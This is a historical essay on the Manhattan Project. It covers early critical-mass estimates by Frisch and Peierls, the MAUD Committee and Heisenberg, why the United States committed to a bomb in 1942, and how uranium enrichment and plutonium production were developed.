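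So the guess was a sensible deduction from a theory, but the best published measurement, Tuve's, contradicted it. They may have been lucky not to look more closely at the literature, because Tuve's value was about three times too low and would have made the bomb look far less practical than it was. Putting his 0.4 barns into their formula instead of 10 multiplies the mass by 25³, or about 15,600, and gives more than nine tons. Even with a realistic allowance for scattering, the answer would have been around a ton.

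The memorandum's cross section was wrong, but Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) conclude in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* that the memorandum's essential physics was correct and that it gave government officials something they could act on.

### British and American estimates in 1941

James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, joined the MAUD Committee and saw that 10 barns was far above Tuve's result. He also suspected that Tuve's result was too low, since it was much smaller than the area of the nucleus, about 1.7 barns. In 1940 and 1941 he and Frisch measured the cross sections with the Liverpool cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. They had only natural uranium, so they had to infer the values for uranium-235.

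By the summer of 1941 the committee thought the fission cross section was probably 2 barns, or 1.5 on a pessimistic view. With its other constants, these values gave critical masses of 9 and 43 kilograms. The 43-kilogram estimate is within 7 percent of the modern figure, partly by luck, because two errors offset each other. The fission cross section was still somewhat too high, and the allowance for scattering was too low. For a working bomb the committee proposed about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of active material, according to the text reprinted in Ptak (2008).

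American reviewers were slower than the British to consider a fast-neutron bomb. Arthur Compton, a physicist at Chicago, chaired a National Academy of Sciences committee that reported three times in 1941. In May its members were still describing a bomb that ran on slow neutrons. Popp and colleagues find this strange, because American scientists had attended MAUD meetings. Ernest Lawrence raised the possibility of a fast-neutron bomb in the second report, in July, while discussing plutonium.

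In its third report, in November, the National Academy of Sciences (1941) committee put the mass needed at between 2 and 100 kilograms. Experiments had shown that neutrons below about 1 MeV cause a small amount of fission in natural uranium, and most of the range came from not knowing which isotope was splitting. If it was only uranium-235, that isotope's fission cross section was about 3 barns, but if uranium-238 was splitting too, the cross section of uranium-235 could be as low as 0.5 barns.

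For a bare sphere, the committee's formula gave 26 kilograms in one case and 720 in the other. Its members expected a thick tamper to halve the critical radius and so reduce the mass to an eighth, or roughly 3 and 90 kilograms. They then allowed for other experimental errors to get the published range. They noted that about a hundredth of a gram of separated uranium-235 would settle the matter, but nobody had that much. They also thought the exact size was not very important, because a larger bomb would do more damage.

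### From formulas to a measured critical mass

In February 1942 Gregory Breit and Robert Oppenheimer reviewed the problem for Compton and arrived at 5 kilograms. By April 1943, when the new bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico held its first conference, Oppenheimer's figure was 60. The physicists there were using a formula that included scattering:

*R* = (π/√3) × √(*L*f × *L*t / (ν − 1)) / (1 + 0.9(ν − 1)σf/σt)

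*L*f is the average distance a neutron travels before causing a fission, and *L*t is the average distance it travels before any collision, leaving out those that barely change its direction. σf and σt are the matching cross sections, and ν is the number of neutrons per fission. With modern values (*L*f = 17 centimeters, *L*t = 4 centimeters and ν = 2.57), the calculated radius is about 9 centimeters and the mass is 55 kilograms. A full computer simulation gives 46 kilograms.

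Including scattering makes the answer less sensitive to the fission cross section. Halving that cross section makes the critical mass about four times as large in this formula, compared with eight times in Frisch and Peierls's. But the answer still depended heavily on the correction in the bottom line of the formula, without which Oppenheimer's constants gave 200 kilograms. His figure of 60 kilograms looks like a slip, since Mark Chadwick got 77 from the same formula and constants.

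Robert Serber, who gave the introductory lectures at Los Alamos, told the staff that they would eventually have to find the critical masses by experiment. Physicists there ran these experiments in 1944 and 1945, once enough material arrived. *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (2021) describes them as the first anywhere with more than 100 grams of pure nuclear material.

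The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, most of the roughly 70 kilograms that Popp and colleagues estimate the United States had produced by mid-August 1945. The bomb used more than the 46-kilogram critical mass of pure uranium-235 partly because a bomb needs more than one critical mass to be efficient, and partly because the uranium was not pure. Impurity raises the critical mass a great deal, to close to 800 kilograms at about 20 percent uranium-235, according to *An elementary method to determine the critical mass of a sphere* (2025).

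### Heisenberg's ton

Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in Germany's uranium research, gave a much worse answer on the day of the Hiroshima bombing. The British were holding him and nine other German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and recording their conversations with hidden microphones. Bernstein and Cassidy's *Bomb Apologetics* reproduces extracts from these conversations.

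At first Heisenberg did not believe that the Americans had used an atomic bomb, because he could not imagine them having ten tons of pure uranium-235. Otto Hahn asked why Heisenberg had once told him that 50 kilograms would be enough. Heisenberg answered that he did not want to commit himself. Later that evening, after a BBC broadcast had convinced him, he explained to Hahn how he would estimate the amount needed.

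He started from the eighty doublings that it takes to split about a kilogram of uranium-235. He took the mean free path as 6 centimeters. A neutron changes direction at random with each collision, so after eighty steps it will typically be √80 steps from where it started, not eighty. That gave him a radius of

6 × √80 ≈ 54 cm,

which he said would be "about a ton". A sphere of uranium that size actually weighs about 13 tons.

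Heisenberg's reasoning was a bigger problem than his arithmetic. The critical radius depends only on the balance between neutrons gained and lost in each generation, however many generations follow. Heisenberg instead asked how large the sphere must be to hold a whole chain of eighty collisions. Bernstein and Cassidy explain that a reasonable first guess for the radius is about one mean free path. With Heisenberg's value of 6 centimeters for that path, the sphere would weigh about 17 kilograms.

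He quickly corrected himself. On 14 August he gave the other internees a lecture in which he properly calculated the critical radius as 6.2 centimeters, which corresponds to about 19 kilograms.

Historians disagree about what Heisenberg knew during the war. An anonymous report to German Army Ordnance in February 1942 put the critical mass between 10 and 100 kilograms, a range that includes the true value. Meyer and Schwarz argue in *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present* (2015) that Heisenberg must have been responsible for that estimate and so knew the answer was in kilograms. They think he talked about tons at Farm Hall to hide how much the Germans knew, in case the British were listening, and used the eighty steps only as a simple explanation for Hahn, a chemist.

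The recordings do not fit this well. A month earlier Heisenberg had laughed at the suggestion that there might be microphones. When he discussed the amount of uranium-235 needed with Hahn, he also said that "quite honestly I have never worked it out". Bernstein and Cassidy believe him and find no convincing evidence of an earlier calculation. The simplest reading is that Heisenberg had come across or guessed a figure in kilograms during the war but never derived it, which would explain why he could not defend it when Hahn reminded him of it.

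### What difference did the wrong number make?

The last column of the table compares each estimate with the modern value of 46 kilograms for a bare sphere, except for the National Academy's range. That range assumed a tamper, which in practice reduces the critical mass to a little under half, so it is compared with about 20 kilograms.

| Date | Author | Material assumed | Estimate | Ratio to the true value |
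|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1939 | Perrin | Natural uranium oxide | 40 tons; 12 tons with a tamper | None, because no critical mass exists |
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | Pure uranium-235 | 0.6 kg | 0.013 |
| July 1941 | MAUD Committee | Pure uranium-235 | 9 kg likely; 43 kg pessimistic | 0.2; 0.9 |
| November 1941 | National Academy of Sciences | Uranium-235 with a tamper | 2 to 100 kg | 0.1 to 5 |
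| February 1942 | Breit and Oppenheimer | Uranium-235 | 5 kg | 0.1 |
| February 1942 | Report to German Army Ordnance | Uranium-235 or plutonium | 10 to 100 kg | 0.2 to 2 |
| April 1943 | Oppenheimer | Pure uranium-235 | 60 kg | 1.3 |
| 6 August 1945 | Heisenberg, to Hahn | Pure uranium-235 | "About a ton"; 13 tons from his radius | 22; 280 |
| 14 August 1945 | Heisenberg, in his lecture | Uranium-235 | About 19 kg, from his radius | 0.4 |

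Frisch and Peierls's estimate was off by a larger factor than the ton that Heisenberg quoted to Hahn. But they had the right material, the right neutrons and the right condition for criticality, so others could improve the estimate by measuring one cross section. Nobody could have found a bomb's critical mass by refining Perrin's 40 tons or Heisenberg's eighty steps.

The later estimates suggest that the bomb did not depend on Frisch and Peierls's mistakenly low estimate of 600 grams. The MAUD Committee's pessimistic figure was about 70 times higher and the National Academy's upper limit more than 160 times higher, yet both groups still concluded that a bomb was feasible. At Frisch and Peierls's estimated production rate of 100 grams a day, 46 kilograms would have taken about 15 months, which is slow but still fast enough to matter in a long war. Nine tons would have taken about 250 years,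 and an estimate that high might well have ended the discussion.

The calculation took little time. Frisch and Peierls apparently produced their memorandum in a few days, and Heisenberg needed eight days at Farm Hall. Heisenberg had written in December 1939, two months before Frisch went to Peierls, that an explosion would need almost pure uranium-235, but he did not then work out how much.

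## Why did the United States commit to a crash program, and why only in 1942?

The American government took three and a half years to commit to building a bomb, although Frisch and Peierls needed only days to argue that one was feasible. News of fission arrived in January 1939, and the Army took charge in the summer of 1942. For most of that time, the officials who controlled the money did not think a bomb could be ready soon enough to affect the war. British scientists persuaded them otherwise in the second half of 1941, shortly before the United States entered the war.

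### What Einstein's letter produced

George Pegram, a physicist at Columbia, made the first approach to the government in March 1939. He telephoned the Navy Department and arranged for Fermi to meet its representatives, who asked Fermi's group to keep them informed and did nothing more. Smyth credits the early efforts mainly to a few foreign-born physicists around Szilard. He writes that American-born physicists were so unused to thinking of their science in military terms that they hardly realized what needed doing.

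Szilard's group got further with Einstein's name. In the letter of 2 August 1939, which WW2DB's *Einstein Letter* reproduces in part, Einstein called extremely powerful bombs conceivable but "much less certain" than a chain reaction. He thought that one bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port, but that such bombs might be too heavy for aircraft. He suggested permanent contact between the administration and the physicists working on chain reactions, but he did not propose an industrial program. As evidence of German interest, he wrote that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

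Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of Roosevelt's, presented the case to the president on 11 October. Roosevelt was noncommittal that day, but Sachs won him over at breakfast the next morning. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Roosevelt summed up Sachs's purpose as making sure "the Nazis don't blow us up".

He set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, with one officer each from the Army and the Navy. In November its members recommended buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide for experiments. The following February the Army and Navy provided $6,000.

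Wellerstein doubts that the letter made much difference to when the United States got a bomb. Roosevelt had already heard about fission from other people, and the committee mainly produced reports. The letter is famous partly because the government inserted it in many early copies of Smyth's book in 1945. Officials had an interest in associating the bomb with a famous pacifist.

### Why the Uranium Committee failed to make the case

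The committee moved slowly. In April 1940 its members heard that Germany had set aside a large part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin for uranium research. They agreed in general terms that the work should go faster, but decided to wait for a measurement of how many neutrons graphite absorbs. In June a group of advisers asked for about $140,000. That month Roosevelt created the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), led by Vannevar Bush, to organize science for the war, and put the Uranium Committee under it. Bush did not approve the first contract, $40,000 for Columbia, until November.

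A year later the NDRC had approved about $300,000 in total for sixteen uranium projects and several million dollars for a single radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

Briggs was a weak advocate, but the case for a bomb was also weak. In 1939 Fermi saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb", though he was confident that his graphite pile would work. Most of the money went to his research, which was expected to lead to power but not a bomb. Nobody in the American program had done the calculation that Frisch and Peierls had done for fast neutrons in pure uranium-235.

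Early in 1941 Ernest Lawrence began pressing for faster work. The physicist Karl Compton, Arthur's brother, passed Lawrence's views on to Bush and warned that Germany was undoubtedly making progress while Briggs was moving too slowly. Bush responded by asking the National Academy of Sciences for a review.

The review did not help much. Compton's *Report of the Uranium Committee*, which Arthur Compton submitted in May, listed three possible military uses of fission:

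- radioactive material to scatter over enemy territory, not before 1943
- power for submarines and other ships, at least three years after the first chain reaction
- bombs, which "can hardly be anticipated before 1945"

The reviewers wanted more money for chain reactions in ordinary uranium and considered separating uranium-235 less urgent. They also reassured the government that the project would mostly employ physicists unsuited to important positions in other defense work.

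The reviewers argued that the country must not risk letting an enemy be first to put fission to military use. But Bush wanted evidence that the research would pay off in a war that might begin soon, and Gosling describes him as disappointed. A second review in July supported the research for scientific reasons but promised no immediate applications. The NDRC approved another $267,000. This was a sensible amount given what Bush knew, because radar was already useful and his reviewers had given him no plan for a bomb.

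### The push from Britain

British scientists had such a plan. The MAUD Committee (1941) described a bomb as destructive as 1,800 tons of TNT. It estimated that a plant costing about £5 million could produce enough uranium-235 for three bombs a month, and that the material for the first could be ready by the end of 1943. The committee's members wrote that they had begun with "more skepticism than belief", and that the Americans were putting most of their effort into nuclear power instead of a bomb.

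Bush and James Conant, the president of Harvard and by then head of the NDRC, saw a draft in July 1941, within days of the disappointing second review. Conant did not receive the official report until October. Gosling thinks the draft turned the American effort around because it contained specific plans from scientists whom Bush, Conant and Roosevelt all respected.

The British had also been sending minutes and reports to Briggs, and could not understand why he hardly responded. In late August Mark Oliphant, the Birmingham physicist who had passed on Frisch and Peierls's memorandum, flew to the United States, officially to discuss radar. *Britain's Early Input* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2014) includes his recollection that Briggs had put the reports in a safe without showing them to his committee. Oliphant then went to a committee meeting. Samuel Allison, a new member,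 remembered him bluntly saying "bomb" and telling them they had no right to work on power plants. Oliphant said the bomb would cost $25 million, and that Britain had neither the money nor the workers to build it.

Oliphant then met with Lawrence, Conant, Bush and Fermi. In September, Lawrence, Arthur Compton and Conant met in Chicago and agreed that the program should go faster. Conant believed that month that nothing significant would happen "unless we get into it with everything we've got", as quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

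Bush and Conant already had the draft of the British findings when Oliphant visited, so they did not depend on him to get the findings out of a locked safe. His visit mattered more because American physicists, who had not seen the British work, learned of it from him and could now press Bush themselves. Szilard later said that Congress ought to create a medal for "meddling foreigners" and give the first one to Oliphant.

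Bush asked the National Academy of Sciences for a third review, this time specifically about a bomb. In November its committee reported that a bomb was feasible within three or four years if the government made every possible effort. It estimated that separation plants would cost $50 million to $100 million and the rest of the work about $30 million. It expected each kilogram of uranium-235 to do as much damage as 30 tons of TNT, about a fifth of the British figure, but still recommended urgent development.

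The British and American reviews were not completely independent, although Smyth treats them as if they were because the Academy's committee did not see the MAUD report. The American reviewers used a secret British calculation of how much of the uranium would split, and they had heard about a British estimate of the blast.

### How approval turned into a production program

On 9 October 1941, without waiting for the third review, Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace. Roosevelt told him to find out as quickly as possible whether a bomb could be built and what it would cost, but not to start production without further permission. He limited discussion of policy to himself, Wallace, Bush, Conant, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall.

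Bush's staff announced the reorganization just before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December. Bush made Lawrence, Arthur Compton and the chemist Harold Urey program chiefs, and they largely took over the work of Briggs's committee. On 18 December Lawrence received $400,000 for one method of separating uranium, more than the NDRC had approved for all sixteen earlier projects combined.

Historians disagree about which step counts as the decision to build the bomb. Roosevelt returned the Academy's report to Bush in January 1942 with a handwritten "OK", but Reed does not regard this as an official go-ahead. He cites the historians Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, who place the basic decision at the October 1941 meeting. Gosling thinks no single decision created the project. October 1941 is a reasonable date for the commitment to find out whether a bomb could be built, but Roosevelt explicitly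 withheld permission to build one then.

The program moved toward production in 1942. On 9 March, Bush (1942) wrote to Roosevelt that he had expedited the work in every way possible and that the United States might be in a race with the enemy. He thought a bomb might be ready in 1944. Roosevelt replied two days later that time was "very much of the essence". In May the program's leaders could not tell which of four ways of making bomb material was best, so they recommended developing all four. This required large plants, which the Army's Corps of Engineers knew how to build.

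The Army started cautiously. Colonel James Marshall, the first head of the Manhattan Engineer District, put off buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted immediately. On 17 September the Army put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen construction of the Pentagon, in charge of the whole project. Within two days he had moved to acquire the site and obtained a higher priority for scarce materials. On 28 December Roosevelt approved full-scale plants and about $500 million.

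| Date | Step | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| February 1940 | First government money, for materials | $6,000 |
| November 1940 | First NDRC contract, with Columbia | $40,000 |
| November 1941 | All sixteen projects approved so far | About $300,000 |
| December 1941 | Lawrence's work on separating uranium | $400,000 |
| Mid-1942 | Proposed budget for 1943, Army and civilian | About $84 million |
| December 1942 | Full-scale plants | About $500 million |

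Ord puts total spending at $15 million before the government was fully committed and $1.8 billion afterwards, or 120 times as much. The sixteen projects approved by November 1941 account for only 2 percent of the $15 million, so nearly all of it must have been spent after Bush's reorganization. Briggs's committee controlled the program for a little over two years, from October 1939 to December 1941. Ord describes the program as stuck in a badly run committee for three years, but the rest of that time went into turning research into a construction project.

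### Did fear of a German bomb drive the decision?

Fear of Germany was present from the beginning, so it alone cannot explain the timing of the commitment. Einstein raised the danger in 1939, the Uranium Committee heard about the Berlin institute in 1940, and Karl Compton and the Academy's reviewers both used the argument in the spring of 1941. These warnings led to only a few hundred thousand dollars in funding. Bush changed course when the British gave him reason to believe that a bomb could be ready during the war.

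That belief also strengthened the fear of a German bomb, because if the Americans could build one, so could the Germans, who might have started earlier. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, finds that American scientists' fears peaked in mid-1942, as the program was moving from research to production. In June 1942 Arthur Compton warned Bush that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping fission bombs in 1943.

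Compton had no intelligence about Germany. He assumed that German physicists were as capable as his own colleagues, and in the same memo he asked for more effort to find out what they were doing. Wellerstein thinks Compton's fear was genuine but notes that it also served his aim of speeding up the American work. At about the same time, German officials were deciding not to expand their own program, because they thought a bomb would take too much effort and that nobody else was likely to succeed either.

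The Americans had other reasons to want a bomb. The MAUD Committee argued that the work would be worthwhile even if the war ended first, since no country would want to be without such a decisive weapon. In November 1941 the Academy's reviewers estimated that it would take 1 to 10 tons of uranium-235 to devastate Germany's military and industrial targets. Their estimate suggests that, even before the large spending began, they saw the bomb as a weapon to use and not only as a way to deter Hitler. Wellerstein, by contrast, describes a gradual shift from a defensive project to an offensive one.

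Fear probably influenced the pace of the project more than the decision to start it. It helps explain why Roosevelt cared so much about time in March 1942, and why the program's leaders would not drop any promising method to save money.

### What the Allies learned about Germany

In late 1943 Groves appointed a group to collect intelligence on enemy atomic research. Britain had much better sources, including Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian chemist who worked for a scientific publisher in Germany. By the end of that year British intelligence had concluded that the German program was making no real progress. Its officers could follow Heisenberg's movements too easily for him to be working on a major secret project, and they saw no sign of the industrial construction needed to build a bomb during the war.

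The British passed this on, but Groves was not convinced. In January 1944 he wrote to Field Marshal John Dill, Britain's military representative in Washington, that he agreed a German atomic weapon was unlikely, but that as long as there were definite grounds for doubt, "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion". He wanted an explanation for the reports that Germany had enough raw material, and for German scientists' early interest in the problem.

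Other leaders became less worried over the next few months. In February 1944 Stimson told a few members of Congress that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". In June he told some of the same people that the United States *had been* in a serious race early in the effort. By then he was using the German threat to justify past spending.

Samuel Goudsmit was the scientific head of Alsos, a mission that followed the Allied armies into Europe to investigate German research. In November 1944, he concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. The mission had by then examined captured documents and laboratories, interviewed scientists and tested river water for radioactivity. Groves seems to have fully accepted his conclusion only in the spring of 1945, once the Allies had seized the German scientists and their materials.

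The project continued at full speed. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come with the British delegation, was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos once it was clear that Germany was not a competitor. He later said that "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be".

### Was the race a mistake?

One reading of this history is that the scientists who urged the government on were tragically mistaken, because Germany had dropped out of the race and their main effect was to bring nuclear weapons into the world sooner, perhaps by years. Without the fear of Hitler, many of them might not have joined, and a peacetime government would have found the expense much harder to justify. Einstein later called signing the letter the "one great mistake in my life", according to Letters of Note's *Einstein's one great mistake* (2009).

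The other reading is that the program was a reasonable precaution. Germany had discovered fission and still had Heisenberg and other excellent physicists. Wellerstein judges that Germany and the United States were in similar positions until 1942. In 1940, Frisch and Peierls thought it quite possible that nobody in Germany had realized that separated uranium could make a bomb, but they also warned that no effective shelter against such a bomb could be provided on a large scale. On this reading, it was better to risk wasting money on an unnecessary program than to risk losing the war by underestimating Germany.

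The second reading is more convincing for 1942. A bomb program that is still in the laboratory is easy to hide, so even good intelligence might not have settled the question. But the argument weakened with time, because a Germany close to a bomb would have needed huge plants. Wellerstein points out in a reply to a reader that once the Americans saw how large and detectable their own program had become, they could believe in a German bomb only by imagining the Germans performing miracles. By late 1944 guarding against a German bomb was no longer a good reason to continue, though the war with Japan gave the project's leaders another one.

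The Americans are easier to fault for doing so little to find out. Compton asked for better intelligence in June 1942, but Groves did not appoint his group until more than a year later. Still, Groves's reply to Dill suggests that earlier evidence would not have slowed him down. He asked for proof that Germany had no bomb program, which the Allies could not get until they occupied the country.

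## What work did the American project do, and where did it save time?

The Manhattan Project spent most of its effort making two metals, uranium-235 and plutonium, in far larger quantities than anyone had made before. When the Army took charge in August 1942, Seaborg's group had just produced a microscopic sample of pure plutonium. By July 1945 the project had enough plutonium to use some in a test, and nearly enough uranium-235 for a bomb.

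Groves learned early that he would have to plan with very little information. On 5 October 1942 he asked the physicists in Chicago how accurately they could estimate the amount of material a bomb would need. He expected them to say within 25 or 50 percent, but they said within a factor of ten. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) quotes a passage from his memoir in which he compares himself to a caterer who has to be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

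Estimates of how much material a bomb needed also kept rising. In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer's group at Berkeley roughly doubled the figure from six months earlier, and in July 1943 Oppenheimer warned that a bomb would take three times as much material as previously thought. Groves ordered the factories without waiting for a firm number. In November 1942 he and the project's other leaders dropped the centrifuge, a spinning machine for separating isotopes. They decided to build full-size plants for the three remaining processes without first testing them in pilot plants, though they later made an exception for plutonium.

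| Commitment | Still unknown at the time | When the answer came |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 1942: Groves tells the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium plants | Whether a chain reaction would work | 2 December 1942 |
| 28 December 1942: Roosevelt approves a full-scale gaseous-diffusion plant | Whether anyone could make the barriers it needed | Winter of 1944–45 |
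| February 1943: builders break ground for the electromagnetic plant | The final design, and whether the equipment would run reliably | March 1943; spring of 1944 |
| February 1943: the Army starts buying land for the plutonium works at Hanford | Whether plutonium releases neutrons when it splits, and whether a gun-type bomb could use it | Later in 1943; July 1944 |

### Three ways to enrich uranium

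The electromagnetic plant (code-named Y-12) at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used a method Lawrence had adapted from his cyclotrons. Inside a vacuum tank, a source fired charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which steered the two isotopes into separate collectors. One pass enriched the uranium a great deal, but each tank could process only a tiny amount at a time. The early plan called for 2,000 sources and collectors to separate 100 grams of uranium-235 a day. At that rate, the 64 kilograms of enriched uranium in the Hiroshima bomb would have taken about 21 months.

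In January 1943 Groves stunned the contractors by demanding that the first "racetrack", a ring of 96 tanks, be running by July. They broke ground a month before the engineers settled the design. Copper was so scarce that the Army wound the magnets with silver borrowed from the Treasury. Accounts of the amount range from 12,000 to 15,000 tons.

When the first racetrack started up that autumn, the tanks leaked and the magnets pulled them out of line. Rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited the coils. Groves shut the racetrack down in December and sent the coils back to the manufacturer. The first four racetracks did not run together until April 1944, four months late. Gosling attributes these troubles to the lack of a pilot plant.

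The gaseous-diffusion plant (K-25) pumped uranium hexafluoride, a gas, through barriers with millions of microscopic holes per square inch. Lighter molecules move slightly faster, so they get through slightly more often. A molecule of the gas has a mass of 349 units if it contains uranium-235 and 352 if it contains uranium-238. Speed varies with the inverse square root of mass, so a single pass can raise the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by a factor of at most

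√(352/349) ≈ 1.0043.

Enriching uranium from 0.7 percent uranium-235 to 90 percent means multiplying the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by nearly 1,300, which takes about 1,700 passes even with perfect barriers. The plant eventually had 2,892 processing tanks.

When the project's leaders approved the gaseous diffusion plant, physicists understood the theory well, but the Columbia group had not yet produced any uranium-235 by this method. No one could make a good enough barrier that would resist the corrosive gas, either. Builders went ahead anyway with a U-shaped complex half a mile long. In late summer 1943 the project lowered the plant's target to about 50 percent uranium-235, which let the builders leave out the most troublesome stages. By mid-1944 even the British, who had championed the method, had given up on it. The plant received its first gas in January 1945.

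The project adopted thermal diffusion (S-50) later than the other two methods. Philip Abelson, who had come close to discovering fission at Berkeley, was developing it for the Navy. He put liquid uranium hexafluoride in the gap between two vertical pipes, one inside the other, then heated the inner pipe with steam and cooled the outer one with water. The lighter isotope gathered near the hot wall, and convection carried it to the top. The bomb program had considered this process in 1940 and 1942 but passed it over both times.

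In the spring of 1944 Oppenheimer suggested using Abelson's slightly enriched uranium to feed the electromagnetic plant. Groves ordered 21 copies of Abelson's plant and gave the contractor 90 days to get them running. The steam came from the gaseous-diffusion plant's power station, which was almost ready, although the plant itself still had no usable barriers.

### Why build them all, and why run them in sequence?

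In the spring of 1942, Conant told Bush that the project should keep several methods going because all of them looked equally promising and unforeseen delays might easily set one back six months or a year. He warned that anyone who dropped a method early "may be betting on the slower horse unconsciously". Groves likewise held that if one method was good and another promising, the project should build both, because time mattered more than money.

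For two years the project treated the methods as competitors. In 1944, when none of them was producing enough, Groves and Oppenheimer began to combine them. An electromagnetic tank can process only a limited number of uranium atoms a day, whatever their isotope. If the uranium fed into it is 0.86 percent uranium-235 instead of 0.7 percent, the same tank collects about a fifth more uranium-235. Feed with 7 percent would give about ten times as much as feed with 0.7 percent.

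The diffusion plants were well suited to the early enrichment because they could process large amounts of uranium. By the spring of 1945 the operators had settled on the best order. Thermal diffusion raised the share of uranium-235 to 0.86 percent, gaseous diffusion raised it further, and the electromagnetic plant did the final enrichment.

Engineers could combine the methods without redesigning the whole system because each plant produced the same substance at a different level of enrichment. Lenfle thinks combining them very probably saved the uranium bomb. That seems right for a bomb in the summer of 1945, since the electromagnetic plant was well behind schedule and the gaseous-diffusion plant had been cut back to partial enrichment.

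### From the first reactor to Hanford

Fermi's reactor in Chicago ran at half a watt on 2 December 1942 and at 200 watts ten days later. Popp and colleagues put the output of a natural-uranium reactor at about three quarters of a gram of plutonium a day per million watts. At 200 watts, Fermi's reactor would have taken about 115,000 years to make the 6.3 kilograms in the Nagasaki bomb. The three production reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, each had a nominal power of 250 million watts. Running steadily, they could together make that much plutonium in 11 days.

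At such high power a reactor needs cooling, but pipes and coolant absorb neutrons and lower *k*, the number of neutrons from each fission that go on to cause another. The engineers did not know *k* accurately enough to tell which coolants would still allow a chain reaction. They first favored helium. Then Fermi measured a higher *k* than expected, high enough to allow water cooling, and DuPont reluctantly switched to water in February 1943. Each Hanford reactor held 200 tons of uranium in 1,200 tons of graphite and needed 75,000 gallons of water a minute.

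DuPont also built a test reactor at Oak Ridge, with air cooling because its engineers had still been considering helium for Hanford. The Hanford production reactors were cooled with water instead, so the test reactor was a poor guide to them. It was also late, starting up on 4 November 1943, more than two months after construction had begun on the water plant for the first Hanford reactor.

The test site helped more with the chemistry. Extracting the plutonium from the irradiated uranium meant scaling up a laboratory procedure by a factor of about a billion. Tests at the Oak Ridge pilot plant showed that a chemical planned for one of the later steps was unsuitable, so Hanford used a different one. The test reactor also supplied Los Alamos with plutonium samples, starting in the spring of 1944.

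The first Hanford reactor began running at significant power just after midnight on 27 September 1944. After about three hours its power started to fall, and by the evening of the next day it had stopped. The following morning it started up again and reached its earlier power level, but then the power fell again.

The cause was xenon-135, a product of fission that absorbs neutrons very strongly. As the reactor ran, xenon built up until *k* fell below 1 and the chain reaction died out. The xenon then decayed over several hours, and the reaction could start again. The design had a margin of only about 1 percent in *k*, which left little room for an absorber nobody had planned for.

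More uranium would raise *k* enough to overcome the xenon, and DuPont's engineers had included many extra fuel tubes to hold it, although some Chicago scientists had complained that the company was being too cautious. Without the tubes, the project might have had to rebuild a reactor that was already dangerously radioactive, and the other two reactors had the same basic design. Operators removed the first batch of irradiated uranium on Christmas Day, and Los Alamos received its first Hanford plutonium on 2 February 1945.

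### The plutonium crisis of 1944

Los Alamos originally planned gun-type bombs for both uranium and plutonium. Its staff concentrated on the plutonium gun because they expected a design that worked for plutonium to need only small changes for uranium.

A gun is slow compared with a chain reaction. At the planned speed of 3,000 feet (about 900 meters) a second, a piece of metal takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to move 10 centimeters, while the chain reaction takes about a millionth of a second. If a stray neutron arrives while the pieces are still coming together, the reaction starts too early and the bomb fizzles. A gun-type bomb therefore works only if stray neutrons are rare.

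Plutonium from a reactor releases too many neutrons. Some of its plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which often splits on its own. This spontaneous fission releases neutrons. Seaborg had warned of the problem, but the early samples came from a cyclotron and contained little plutonium-240. The first reactor-made samples, which reached Los Alamos in April 1944, had a spontaneous fission rate five times that of the cyclotron samples. Removing the plutonium-240 would have meant separating isotopes even closer in mass than those of uranium, and plutonium was supposed to avoid the need for isotope separation.

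Physicists repeated the measurements until July and kept getting the same result. On 17 July the project's leaders stopped work on the plutonium gun, ten weeks before the first Hanford reactor ran. According to Lenfle, they now had no bomb design that would work with plutonium, and not enough enriched uranium for the gun design.

The only way left to use plutonium was implosion, which compresses it from all sides at once. This is much faster than a gun, so a stray neutron is less likely to start the chain reaction too early. A small group under the physicist Seth Neddermeyer had been studying implosion since 1943 as a low priority. The mathematician John von Neumann visited late that year and suggested that faster compression would work better and need less plutonium, which got Oppenheimer interested.

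Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around implosion within two weeks. He arranged to stop the plutonium-gun work in a way that would let his staff resume it within a month if the measurements turned out to be wrong. Conant sent every scientist Chicago and Oak Ridge could spare and hired all the machinists he could find.

Gillier and Lenfle, in *Experimenting in the Unknown*, find that the implosion researchers lacked theoretical knowledge, suitable instruments and an established organization. Nuclear physicists had to work in hydrodynamics, the study of how fluids move, because metal under enough pressure flows like a liquid. Several groups tried overlapping approaches to each problem. The researchers settled on a design around the end of February 1945.

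The crisis showed the danger of building before the research was finished. The project had built enormous plants to make plutonium for a bomb design that could not work. It could recover because Oppenheimer and Groves had continued work on a second design when it seemed unnecessary.

Ord suggests that not knowing about the problem earlier may have helped, because the project might otherwise have abandoned plutonium altogether. That is plausible for late 1942, when DuPont already thought it unlikely that anyone could mass-produce plutonium by 1945. But with an early warning, the project might instead have put more people to work on implosion a year sooner.

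### What set the finishing date?

The supply of uranium-235 determined when the uranium bomb was ready. Los Alamos fixed the design in February 1945, almost six months before Hiroshima, and was confident enough not to test it. A test would in any case have used up nearly all the enriched uranium that Oak Ridge had produced by mid-August.

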